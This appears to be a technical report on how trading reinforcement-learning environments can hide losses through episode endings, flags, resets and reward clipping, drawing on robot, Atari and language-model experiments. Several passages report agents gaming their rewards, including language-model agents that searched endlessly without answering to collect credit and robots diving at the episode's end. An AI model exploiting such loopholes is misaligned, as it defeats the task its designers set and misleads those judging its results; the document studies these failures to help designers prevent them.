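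Suppose an account earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, so its value is 100 if it never breaks a limit. If it breaks one at every step and α is 0.9, its value is 0.9/(1 − 0.891), or about 8.3. The agent would need to earn 12 times as much per step to make up for the violations. At the same γ, a real ruin risk of 0.0001 lowers the value by only 1%. The warning therefore gives the agent a much stronger reason to change its behaviour, and does so long before any ruin occurs.

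The theory requires rewards that are never negative, which is a serious restriction for trading. If an agent loses 1 per step, its value is −100 if it never violates the limits and −8.3 if it violates them at every step, so it does better by violating them. The same incentive makes bankruptcy attractive to an agent with negative rewards. The factor α also shrinks a loss in the same step as a violation, so a loss of 500 counts as 50 when α = 0.1.

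Adding a constant to every reward avoids the problem if the constant is at least as large as the worst possible loss. Milosevic and colleagues prove that such a constant directly rewards survival, in proportion to the probability of surviving until a random stopping time. But a constant of 500 would be far larger than ordinary gains of 1, and the agent might learn little besides survival. Keeping the true profit and loss as the reward and applying α only to the discount factor would preserve large losses. However, this would still reward violations when the agent expects to lose money, and their proofs don't cover it.

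Tests of the method covered simulated walking and robot tasks with safety limits, but not trading. Across eight robot tasks, the method broke the limits much less often than an unconstrained algorithm while keeping competitive rewards. In one task, which involved a car, a variant with a fixed setting either missed the safety target or lost most of its reward. According to the paper, the method discourages violations but does not rule them out.

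The survival probability in this method also depends on γ, because γ affects the random stopping time. If α is below 1 only because the account has a true 0.0001 chance of ruin per day, the measured survival probability at γ = 0.99 is 99%. The same account has a 22% chance of ruin within ten years, so a designer who requires 99% survival could approve it without noticing that risk.

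## What published trading environments do when an episode ends

The calculations identify settings that can hide a loss, and the code of published trading environments shows which of those settings people build in. Readers can't tell from the code what an agent has learnt, because an agent may never discover a loophole and users can change most of the defaults.

FinRL Contest's *Overview*, a survey for a series of trading competitions, reports that many open-source market environments are out of date and define states, actions and rewards differently. Most projects don't put a date or version number on their documentation, so this section describes it as of early December 2026 unless a version is given.

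The comparison below covers eight environments. Gym Trading Env's *Environment Quick Summary* describes one for trading a single pair, such as Bitcoin against the dollar, and QTrade's *Gym Trading Environment* uses gold futures as its example. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.trading* contains FinancialRegimeEnv, an artificial market in the TorchRL library. rlportfolio's *PortfolioOptimizationEnv* is for dividing capital among several assets. FinRL Contest's *StockTradingEnv_FinRLMeta* and *StockTradingEnv_gym_anytrading* describe two stock-trading environments, which are variants of the older projects FinRL-Meta and gym-anytrading. TensorTrade is a kit for assembling an environment from parts, and TensorTrade's *Stopper* describes the part that ends an episode. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) includes a currency-trading task in version 1.0 of its suite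 of realistic problems.

| Environment | What ends an episode | Flag at the end | Positions still open at the end | Reward | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym Trading Env | End of the data, an optional step limit, or an account value of zero or less | Truncation for the data and the step limit, termination for the account value | Count at market value | Logarithm of the account's growth in each step | Possible with borrowing or short positions |
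| PyTorch, FinancialRegimeEnv | 252 steps | Truncation | Stay open | Profit or loss on sale, a tenth of each price move while holding, minus fees | Impossible, as there is no cash account |
| FinRL Contest, FinRL-Meta variant | End of the data | The documentation calls it termination | Count at market value | Change in the account's value × 0.0001 | Only if every share becomes worthless |
| FinRL Contest, gym-anytrading variant | End of the data | The documentation calls it termination | Stay open and never enter the reward | Sale price minus purchase price, on sale only | Only if the shares become worthless |
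| TensorTrade | End of the data or a loss limit | One "done" signal for both | Depends on the reward | The user's choice | The loss limit normally comes first |
| QTrade | End of the data or a step limit (400 in the example) | Termination for the data, truncation for the step limit | Automatic closure | Logarithmic return of trades closed in that step, minus commission | No documented stopping rule |
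| rlportfolio | End of the data | Termination | Count at market value | Logarithm of the account's growth in each step | Only if every holding becomes worthless |
| Gym4ReaL, by Salaorni and colleagues | 18:00 on each trading day, after 10 hours | Not specified | Forced closure | Price change times position, minus fees | Impossible, as the stake is fixed |

As documented, none of these environments includes options trading, so none has a direct counterpart to the insurance claim that arrives sixty steps after its premium. An agent can still produce a similar record with ordinary trades, for instance by adding to losing positions until the price recovers, which yields many small gains and an occasional very large loss.

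### Losing positions that the agent never has to sell

In TorchRL's FinancialRegimeEnv, an agent can keep most of a loss out of its return by not selling. Each episode simulates a trading year of 252 daily steps, and the agent can buy, sell or hold at each step. The logarithm of the price changes each day by a normally distributed random amount, with a standard deviation of about 1.3%. Despite the environment's name, volatility and average growth stay the same throughout an episode. A one-day fall of 10% would be more than eight standard deviations, so sudden crashes practically never happen, but the price gradually falls by 40% or more over the year in about one episode in 400.

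The agent receives its full profit or loss, as a fraction of the purchase price, only when it sells. While it holds a position, it receives a tenth of each day's percentage price move, which a comment in the code calls a shaping reward (an extra reward meant to guide learning). The episode stops after step 252, and the code does not sell any open position.

Suppose the agent buys at 100 on the first day and the price drifts down to 60 by the last.

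| Part of the reward | Agent sells on the last step | Agent leaves the position open |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for buying | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| A tenth of each daily price move | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Loss on sale | −0.40 | 0 |
| Fee for selling | −0.06 | 0 |
| Total | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| Total without fees | −0.45 | −0.05 |

The daily moves contribute −0.05 rather than −0.04 because each is a percentage of a lower price than the one before, and they add up to about 50%. The owner has lost 40% in both cases. Without fees, an agent that leaves the position open receives only a ninth of the penalty it would get for selling.

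The observation includes the agent's holding, its purchase price and the number of steps so far, which is all the agent needs to learn to sell profitable positions and keep losing ones. Ignoring fees, a policy that buys on the first day and always sells on the last averages a reward of 0.08. A policy that also buys on the first day but sells on the last only if the position is in profit averages 0.13, with a sale in 60% of episodes. The asset gains an average of 7% under both policies.

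This gap can make a losing trade look profitable. If a user changes the drift setting from 0.05 to −0.07, the asset loses an average of 5% a year. Buying it and selling only at a gain still gives an average reward of +0.05, so an agent trained in that market has a reason to buy.

The default fee happens to discourage this. It is 0.001 times the price, or 0.10 at a price of 100, but profits are expressed as fractions, so a single fee cancels a profit of 10%. An agent that buys at 100 then averages −0.03 even if it sells only when the sale is still profitable after the fee, so it does better to stay out of the market. If the user starts prices at 1 instead of 100, the fee falls to 0.1% of the purchase price and the agent can exploit the loophole again.

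TorchRL correctly signals a truncation after step 252, so a training program can add an estimate of the open position's value. Even a perfect estimate would not restore the missing loss, because in a longer episode the agent could keep holding the position and never receive the full penalty. Holding would only prevent it from buying again until it sold. Changing the flag or the episode length does not fix this, because the fault is in the reward.

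FinRL Contest's gym-anytrading variant always gives zero reward for holding. In the same example, selling the shares gives −40 and keeping them gives 0. The reward is also the price difference on a single share, although each purchase uses as much of the account's cash as possible. With the standard starting capital of 1,000,000, a loss on nearly 10,000 shares counts the same as a loss on one. Trading costs reduce the account's cash but not the reward.

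The loophole would be harder to exploit here than in TorchRL's environment, because the agent observes only recent prices and price changes, not its own holding or purchase price. But it could come close with a simple rule of selling after the price has risen and holding after it has fallen.

QTrade also counts only closed trades by default, but it closes every position when the episode ends. The 40% fall then appears as a logarithmic return of ln 0.6, or −0.51, before commission. The loss can still be counted late, so with discounting, an agent gains by taking profits early and putting off losses. The documentation suggests basing the reward on the account's total value instead, which amounts to marking to market, because long episodes with few closed trades train poorly. This would also stop the agent from postponing losses.

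Gym Trading Env, rlportfolio, the FinRL-Meta variant and Gym4ReaL count price changes at every step, so an agent cannot keep a loss out of its rewards by leaving its position open. For an account fully invested in the falling asset, the rewards in the first two add up to −0.51 whether or not the agent sells. In the FinRL-Meta variant, an account of 1,000,000 loses 400,000, which gives a total reward of −40 after scaling.

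### One end, several flags

Until 2022, trading environments written for Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, marked the end of an episode with a single value, `done`. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many training programs ignored it. Gym 0.26 replaced `done` with two values, `terminated` and `truncated`. A training program should set the value of later rewards to zero only if `terminated` is true.

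The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, says most users didn't know the difference between the two kinds of ending because documentation was missing. On 21 July 2022, it checked the first four tutorials that Google returned for DQN, a widely taught learning algorithm, and only one handled both kinds correctly. The developers rejected solutions that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept ignoring time limits without warning.

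Separate flags for termination and truncation help only if environments use them consistently, and trading environments differ in which one they set when the price data runs out. Gym Trading Env signals a truncation. rlportfolio signals a termination and always sets `truncated` to false. QTrade also signals a termination, on the grounds that an episode is complete when no data remains. The data can run out whatever state the account is in, and a real account would go on trading the next day, so truncation fits better unless the task really ends on that date.

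In these environments the wrong flag probably does little harm. rlportfolio includes all gains and losses up to the last date, and its agent chooses new portfolio weights every day. Each day's reward depends mainly on that day's weights, so the value of later trading hardly affects which weights are best, apart from the cost of changing them. QTrade has already closed all positions when the episode ends, so setting the final state's value to zero leaves out only future trades. The error also shrinks with distance from the end. At γ = 0.99, it has almost no effect on most decisions in a price history of several thousand days, but it affects every decision in a 50-step episode.

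The choice of starting dates also affects how well an agent can estimate what follows a truncation. If a user of Gym Trading Env sets a maximum episode length, each episode starts at a random point in the data, so the day one episode stops falls in the middle of others, and the agent can learn from those what tends to happen next. By default, the agent also starts with a random position, so it experiences positions it did not choose. Bootstrapping depends on this kind of variety. In rlportfolio, every episode covers the same dates, and the agent never trades beyond the last one.

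Software that connects an environment to a training program can again discard the distinction between termination and truncation. OpenEnv's *FinRL Environment* makes FinRL's stock-trading environment available over a network, and the reply to each step contains a single `done` value. Its example for the Stable-Baselines3 library returns results in the old four-part format, even though OpenEnv is current software (the latest stable version is 0.4.1). If episodes in the underlying environment end only when the data run out, as they do in FinRL Contest's two variants, a user who knows this can treat every ending as a truncation, but a general-purpose training program cannot infer this from `done` alone.

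### Automatic resets in parallel markets

When a program trains on many markets in parallel, an automatic reset can put a fresh account into the learning target. This can happen with the FinRL-Meta variant because its observations include the account's cash and shares.

Suppose an account starts with 1,000,000 and reaches the end of the data with 50,000 in cash and 550,000 in shares. In Gymnasium's same-step mode, the observation returned at that point shows 1,000,000 in cash, no shares, and prices from the first day of the data. If a program treats the ending as a truncation but estimates the account's future value from that observation, it values the account as though it had never lost the 400,000. This is the refill error calculated earlier.

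Overwriting the final observation on reset was once standard behaviour. Gymnasium's *Vector*, documentation for an older version, describes it, and Towers confirms that all parallel environments in version 0 worked this way. Version 1.0 delayed the reset to the next call by default, and version 1.1 let users choose the reset mode. Each mode needs its own training code because the modes differ in how many calls an episode takes. The field that stores the true final observation was also renamed from `final_observation` to `final_obs`, so older code may look for it under the wrong name.

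According to *The Value of Autoresetting*, an environment with the delayed reset ignores the agent's action on the call that performs the reset. A program that doesn't exclude that step can therefore record a purchase that never happened, followed by the arrival of a million in cash.

TorchRL handles the problem automatically when it runs Gym environments in parallel. PyTorch describes a component that restores the real final observation and saves the new observation for the start of the next episode. Versions of Gym before 0.22 did not return the final observation, so TorchRL uses "not a number" values instead. These spoil any calculation that uses them, so the mistake is much easier to notice than it would be if the final observation showed a plausible account with its starting capital restored.

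In some environments, even the correct final observation doesn't include the account balance. QTrade's default observations contain only market data, while Gym4ReaL's contain recent price changes, the time of day and the current position. A neural network given only these inputs must assign the same value to a depleted account and a full one when the inputs match. It also can't learn to take less risk as the account shrinks, unlike the agent in Chen's calculations, which played safe until it had built up a buffer.

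### Bankruptcy, loss limits and fixed stakes

Of the eight environments, only Gym Trading Env documents a rule for an account that reaches zero. Its positions are multiples of the account's value, negative for bets that the price will fall, and users can choose any size. Its *Tutorial* explains what happens at −10, where the agent borrows and sells Bitcoin worth ten times the account. If the price rises by 10%, buying the Bitcoin back uses up the whole account. After a rise of 15%, the account would owe half its original value. At −1, the account doesn't reach zero until the price doubles.

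The environment signals a termination when the account reaches zero or less, which is right for an account that can no longer trade. But the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the new account value to the old one, which is undefined when the new value is zero or less. The documentation doesn't specify a substitute reward for this last step. If a program used 0, the agent would lose its future rewards but receive no penalty for the lost money. Anyone who allows leveraged positions therefore needs to check this reward and, if necessary, replace it with a large negative number. The documentation already strongly recommends a custom reward function.

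The agent gets a warning before bankruptcy because one of its inputs is the current position as a share of the account, which changes as prices move. If the price rises 9%, a position of −10 becomes −109, because the debt has grown and only a tenth of the account is left.

An account can also lose almost everything without triggering the rule. In the tutorial, an agent that picks positions at random loses 98.28% of its money while Bitcoin rises 423%, and the episode continues to the end of the data. The rewards add up to −4.1, so the return includes the whole loss.

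Other environments, such as TensorTrade, end an episode earlier, when losses pass a set level. The training environment of Freqtrade, a bot that people can also run on live markets, does the same. In an undated copy of Freqtrade's code, the default limit is a fall of 80%, after which a reset restores the recorded profit to its starting value. The limit does not cap the loss on the step that crosses it, so the episode leaves out only what would have happened to the remaining money. An account that has lost 80% without borrowing can lose at most another 20% of its starting value, so stopping there hides much less than a floor on a leveraged account's value can.

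By default, Freqtrade's agent receives no information about its position or current profit. Users can add both, but not when they test a strategy on past prices. The code describes the built-in reward function as a showcase, not for live production, and the Freqtrade documentation warns that the training environment differs from the real world.

TensorTrade has changed how users specify its loss limit. According to the release notes for version 1.0.3, published by carlogrisetti, a setting of 0.90 used to stop an episode after a 10% loss, and a setting of 0.10 now does so. A user who upgraded but left the setting at 0.90 in an old script would have raised the limit from a 10% loss to a 90% loss.

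A training example in TensorTrade's *Overview* sets this limit to 0.6, which means a 40% loss in older versions and a 60% loss in newer ones. The same script sets γ to 0 and turns on reward clipping. In RLlib, the training library the script uses, that option keeps only the sign of each reward, according to Ray's *Algorithm Configuration API*, so losses of $1 and $50,000 both become −1. With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything after the next reward, so ending the episode can't lower the value of the action that caused it. The loss limit then affects only which situations the agent experiences.

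These settings do no harm in the example, where the price follows a smooth wave between 50 and 150 without randomness. An agent that correctly predicts the direction of the next move will never take a large loss. On real prices, the same script would reward a trade that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a very large amount, because clipping makes the gain and the loss equal in size.

The trading task in Gym4ReaL doesn't model an account, so the agent can't go bankrupt. The agent makes 120 decisions a day, one every five minutes between 8:00 and 18:00, and each position is worth a fixed €100,000. It holds nothing overnight, so a price jump between two trading days can't cause it a loss, either in the simulation or in a live account that follows the same rule. The episode accurately represents the task for a single day.

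The fixed stake becomes unrealistic over many days. An agent that lost 1% of its stake every day would have lost the whole €100,000 after 100 days, yet it would still trade €100,000 on the next. This suits a trading desk whose bank covers its losses, because the reward counts every loss in full. A small investor with only €100,000 would have nothing left to trade with, and the agent's return would not account for the trading that investor could no longer do.

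The data may also understate the risk. Gym4ReaL's *TradingEnv* uses euro–dollar prices from 2019 to 2022, and Salaorni and colleagues remove every day with a gap of more than five minutes. If some gaps came from disorderly trading, the data would omit the days when the agent's strategy was most likely to fail. In a test year, the trained agents did not consistently earn more than holding a long or a short position throughout each day, but their daily results varied much less. That lower variation is weak evidence about rare losses, because the test covers only one year of a heavily traded currency pair.

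### Forced sales in turbulent markets

The FinRL-Meta variant has an optional rule for crises. Each day the environment calculates a turbulence index, which FinRL Contest describes as a risk indicator that rises with volatility. If the index reaches a threshold set by the user, the environment replaces the agent's orders with an order to sell every stock and blocks purchases until the index falls below the threshold.

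Suppose the market falls by 20% on one day and by 25% on the next, a total of 40%. The rule can't prevent the first loss, because the index rises only once that day's prices are known. If the environment then sells everything, the account loses 20% instead of 40%. But if the market recovered on the second day instead, the account would miss the gain.

The sale order covers at most `hmax` shares of each stock a day, the normal limit on the size of a trade, although the documentation calls it a full liquidation. With a limit of 100, as in OpenEnv's example configuration, an account with 1,000 shares of one company needs ten turbulent days to sell them all.

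The rule protects the account by overriding the agent on turbulent days. Every action then leads to the same sale, so the agent learns nothing about which action is best. Without the rule, its choices on those days would depend on what the neural network learned from calmer ones. This is dangerous if the live system lacks the rule or has a higher threshold, because the agent then has to make decisions in a crash that it never had to make in training.

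The rule also makes large positions look safer on the days before a crisis, because the simulated crash causes a loss of 20% instead of 40%. The smaller loss is realistic if the live account follows the same rule and can sell at similar prices. But the simulation fills every order at that day's price for a cost of 0.1%, however many other investors are selling, and a real account may get a much lower price. The agent observes the turbulence index, so it could learn to reduce its holdings as the index approaches the threshold, but only if the loss in training is large enough to make that worthwhile. A designer can preserve the full loss by training the agent without a threshold and adding the forced sale only to the live account.

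## Experiments on time limits and reward clipping in games and simulated robots

Controlled experiments show which loopholes agents learn to exploit. Most experiments that vary when episodes end or the range of rewards use video games and simulated robots, where training takes little compute and falls or lost lives are easy to count. The main findings date from 2016 to 2020, and several results from 2026 extend them.

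### Diving at the finish

In the Last Moment problem, the best plan is to jump into the trap on the final step. Pardo and colleagues point out that only an agent that can observe the remaining time can learn this plan. An agent without that information does better to stay where it is.

The same pattern appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward and staying upright. It was trained in 300-step episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When the robot's inputs included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some extra distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Agents trained in the same episodes without this input did not learn to dive. A trading agent that sells crash insurance only in the last days of an episode would be exploiting the episode's end in the same way.

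Hiding the remaining time from the agent is a poor remedy, though, because the same robot position then leads to different returns depending on how much time is left, and the agent can learn only their average. Across 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the inputs improved performance and stability. Without this input, training often broke down when γ was 1, and some Hopper agents learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. An agent may also infer the time from other inputs, such as the distance it has covered. In a trading environment that replays the same dates in every episode, it could infer the date from recent prices.

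Another of their tasks shows how a deadline can lead an agent to take more risk. A car in a queue earns a reward only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should never overtake. With nine steps left and nine places to go, staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, while overtaking every time succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. The agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. A trading agent that earns a bonus for reaching a profit target by the end of the episode would have a similar reason to gamble when it is behind.

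### Hopping for a million steps

Agents trained in short episodes can still learn to take later rewards into account. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a reward of 50 in one corner and a reward of 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and each episode had a time limit of three steps. The agents learned three different policies, depending on how the program treated the time limit.

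| Treatment of the three-step limit | Policy the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Termination, with no clock | Head for the nearest goal, even if there is no time to reach it |
| Termination, with the remaining time as an input | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
| Truncation, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth 50 |

Only the last policy suits an agent that will keep moving after three steps, and the agent learned it without experiencing a longer episode.

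In Hopper, an agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time, after training in episodes of only 200 steps. In another task, a robot learned to push a cube to a series of targets. Its training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but the test lasted 1,000. Agents that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than agents that treated it as a termination.

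The method suits these tasks well because similar states recur. A robot that is upright after 200 steps is in much the same state as it was after 50, so the agent has already learned that state's value from the middle of other episodes. An agent that has sold an option may have no such experience to draw on, because if it always starts with an empty account, it never keeps a contract open for longer than one episode.

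Handling time limits incorrectly can also look like a different problem. In another grid world, learning got worse as the program stored more past experience for reuse, which suggested that the size of the store needed tuning. After Pardo and colleagues added bootstrapping at the time limit, its size hardly mattered.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with a different algorithm and physics simulator, running each experiment ten times. Bootstrapping at the time limit again clearly improved results, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the limit more often than the others. Most published trading environments also end nearly every episode at a limit or at the end of the data. But a robot's current speed and balance affect many later rewards, so these results are a better guide to agents with long-lived or illiquid positions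 than to agents that can rebalance cheaply every day.

Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 now include the 2018 correction as a standard feature, but some trading environments and connecting software still send the wrong end-of-episode signal.

Removing every ending from the data can also harm training. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained agents on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. On a scale where random play scores about 0 and ideal play about 1, an older algorithm called A2C scored 0.996. When Luo hid the termination signal but let the game continue to reset, the score fell to 0.0007. An artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992. This version of A2C evidently needed something to break up the stream of experience, but a fixed timer was enough, so the test does not show how accurate the signal has to be. Catch also has no equivalent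 of a debt that a reset could erase.

### Robots that always start upright

How an episode starts matters as well as how it ends. In the simulator that Reda and colleagues used, robots normally begin each episode in almost the same pose, much as most simulated trading accounts begin with the same cash and no positions. The researchers compared agents trained from these poses with agents trained from a wide range of poses. The table gives their average test scores.

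| Robot | Trained and tested on similar poses | Trained on similar poses, tested on varied ones | Trained and tested on varied poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, performed very poorly when it started in an unfamiliar pose. Training from varied starting poses helped, but it made the task much harder, and the score stayed far below the original. The varied training did not help HalfCheetah, perhaps because that robot settles into a stable position from almost any start.

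Designers of trading agents face the same choice. If every training episode and every test begins with a full account, the tests can't show how the agent behaves after losing half its money. Starting some episodes with depleted accounts and losing positions would show this, but it would slow training and probably lower the average score.

### Reward clipping in 57 Atari games

DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari games in 2015, clipped both rewards and learning errors to between −1 and 1 so the same settings could work for every game. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues tested how this clipping affected agents. They trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games with clipping, without it, and with a method called Pop-Art in its place.

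Pop-Art rescales large rewards instead of clipping them. It keeps a running average and standard deviation of the learning targets and trains the network on the normalised targets. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that all existing predictions stay the same in the original units.

Clipping did make training more stable. Without it, the typical size of the network's learning signal varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two.

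The benefit is even clearer when one agent learns all the games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained such an agent with and without clipping. The table shows its median score over the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 0.3% |
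| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without reward clipping, the standard agent learned almost nothing, while the agent with Pop-Art performed nearly as well as it had with clipping. Clipping had helped agents handle rewards that differed greatly in size between games, but by 2018 Pop-Art was a better solution. Reward size is a smaller problem for an agent that trades in a single market, because its designer can divide all rewards by one suitable number.

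Clipping also changed what the agents learned to do, because when all large rewards become 1, an agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as a pellet. The agent trained with clipping therefore had no extra incentive to eat ghosts, while the Pop-Art agent learned to chase them and scored higher.

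Training on the true rewards did not always lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead. A trading agent trained without clipping but with a low γ could have the same problem, because it would learn from the full size of a quick profit but still give little weight to its later consequences.

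Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of only 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. Scores rose dramatically in some games and fell sharply in others. The experiment removed clipping from both rewards and learning errors at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The changes in behaviour that van Hasselt and colleagues describe all involve large gains, so their examples don't cover the case that matters most for an insurance seller, a large loss that clipping shrinks.

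### Learning from a rare large number

A smaller experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues comes closer to the case of rare large losses. A network had to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Nearly all the answers lay between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed a low learning rate to stay stable on the rare examples, which slowed its learning from the common ones. Normalising the answers allowed a higher learning rate, but each rare example then disturbed the predictions for the common ones. Pop-Art, which preserves existing predictions when the normalisation changes, performed much better than either method.

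This suggests that a network can learn from rare extreme outcomes without clipping them. However, the network could recognise the rare case from its input, a row of sixteen ones, and the same input always had the same answer. Market crashes are rarely so easy to recognise in advance from the available data.

In Luo's 2026 tests, when the rewards in Catch were multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. But Pop-Art did not help when the rewards were very small, and both versions scored close to zero. Daily trading profits are often tiny fractions of the account, so a designer may need to scale them up even when using Pop-Art.

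Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium now offer normalisation as an alternative to DQN's tight clipping, and some recent systems compress large values instead. One is Disco103, a learning rule that researchers obtained by automated search and the main subject of Luo's paper. It converts a value x into

f(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

The network learns the average of the converted values, and the program converts that average back. This gives the correct value when the outcome is certain, but it understates rare large losses. For the trade that earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 200 with probability 1%, the converted outcomes are 0.415 and −13.4. Their average is 0.277, which converts back to +0.63, although the trade loses 1.01 on average. The estimate turns negative only when the chance of the loss exceeds 3%, six times the true break-even point of 0.5%. Luo did not test rare losses,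 so it is unknown whether this would mislead a complete Disco103 agent. But the calculation shows that removing a clip can still leave rare large losses understated if the program compresses large values in another way.

### One large loss and several small recoveries

Clipping can reward an agent for causing damage and then repairing it. The clearest example is in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026 by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that trained the options market maker). They train language models to carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding an object in a simulated house and putting it in the right place. A second language model checks which conditions for success each step has met, broken or repaired. The program turns these results into a progress score between 0 and 1, and the reward for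 each step is the change in the score, clipped to ±0.3.

The rewards add up to the final score unless they are clipped, so without clipping, an agent earns nothing by breaking something and repairing it. The table shows a task with three conditions, each depending on the one before. While the first is broken, the other two count for only 37% and 14% of their normal weight.

| Event | Progress score afterwards | Actual change | Clipped reward |
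|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| It repairs the damage | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| It meets the condition again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The same happens with money. If an account loses 83 in one day and regains 50 and 33 over the next two, and the program clips daily rewards to ±30, the rewards add up to +30 although the account is back where it started. Prices that fall suddenly and recover gradually would produce this pattern repeatedly.

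The agents did not learn to exploit the loophole. In three training runs with 57,600 attempts at household tasks, an agent broke and repaired the same condition in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts. The share rose in the middle of training and then fell. On average, clipping slightly reduced the total reward, because it removed more credit for genuine progress than it added through these cycles. Clipping may still have hurt performance on a shopping task, where agents with the clip at 0.3 completed 63.0% of purchases, compared with 67.7% for agents without an effective clip and 65.9% for agents that received no progress rewards. These figures are only suggestive, because they come from the same tasks used to choose the settings.

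Other loopholes in the same project did affect behaviour. In one experiment, agents received rewards for progress but no penalties for undoing it, which amounts to clipping every loss to zero. Between the first and second halves of training, rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. In another, agents answered questions using a search engine and earned credit for finding relevant facts. When this credit was the only addition to the normal reward, they eventually searched three times on every question and never answered, so their accuracy dropped to zero. When Chen and colleagues added a bonus for giving a supported answer and a penalty for ending without one, accuracy reached 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training.

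The difference may be due to how often each opportunity arises. An agent can put off its answer on every question, but it rarely breaks and repairs the same condition by chance, so it has few opportunities to discover that doing so increases its reward. If the same is true of trading, the most dangerous loopholes are those available in every episode, such as leaving a losing position open in an environment that counts only completed sales. The penalty for ending without an answer works like a forced sale on the last day, because both penalize the agent for what it leaves unfinished.

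### Catastrophes that agents forget

An agent can forget what it has learned about a loss, even if the return includes every loss. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018, first posted in 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player walks left or right on a hill that rises to the right and earns more for standing higher up. If the player goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the episode ends.

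DQN quickly learned to stay near the top of the hill without falling, but with more training it drifted into always walking right and fell off again. The algorithm learns from a store of past steps, and once the agent stops falling, falls make up a shrinking share of that store. The network's estimates for the edge of the hill then drift until nothing discourages the agent from going there. The same happened with Cart-Pole, a standard task about balancing a pole on a cart, where DQN settled into a steady rate of failures. Lipton and colleagues note that a large penalty for falling doesn't prevent this, since the agent forgets the penalty along with the fall.

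The remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability that each state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program saves the states just before it in a permanent list of dangerous states and puts earlier ones in a list of safe states. The second network trains on equal numbers from both lists, so dangerous states always make up half of its training examples. The program then subtracts λ times the estimated probability from the main agent's learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

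On the hill, every agent with this penalty stopped falling within 14 episodes. Agents also did much better on Cart-Pole, but only with a wide fear radius. With a radius of five steps, the warning sometimes came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used 20. Simply replaying past catastrophes more often did no better than plain DQN. This suggests that showing a trading agent the 2008 crisis more often may not fix it, although the evidence comes from toy problems.

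The results in Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the penalty led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest, the agents scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to trade deaths for points. A higher return is therefore not evidence of fewer catastrophes, even when the training method is designed to prevent them.

The penalty can also lower the agent's average reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate danger estimate, the reduction is at most λε per step, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends in dangerous states. If λ is 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε is 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee is useful only if the best policy almost never goes near danger. Someone must also tell the program what counts as a catastrophe and choose a suitable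 radius.

### Falls and market crashes

A trading agent can forget in a similar way. A robot that walks well stops experiencing falls. Markets still crash after a trading agent stops selling insurance, but the agent no longer pays claims when they do. Suppose it still sells on 1% of days, chosen at random, and a crash happens once in 2,500 days. It then pays a claim only once in 250,000 simulated days on average, so a store of its last 100,000 steps contains no claim about two thirds of the time. The agent could start selling regularly again, even though the simulator produces crashes at the right rate.

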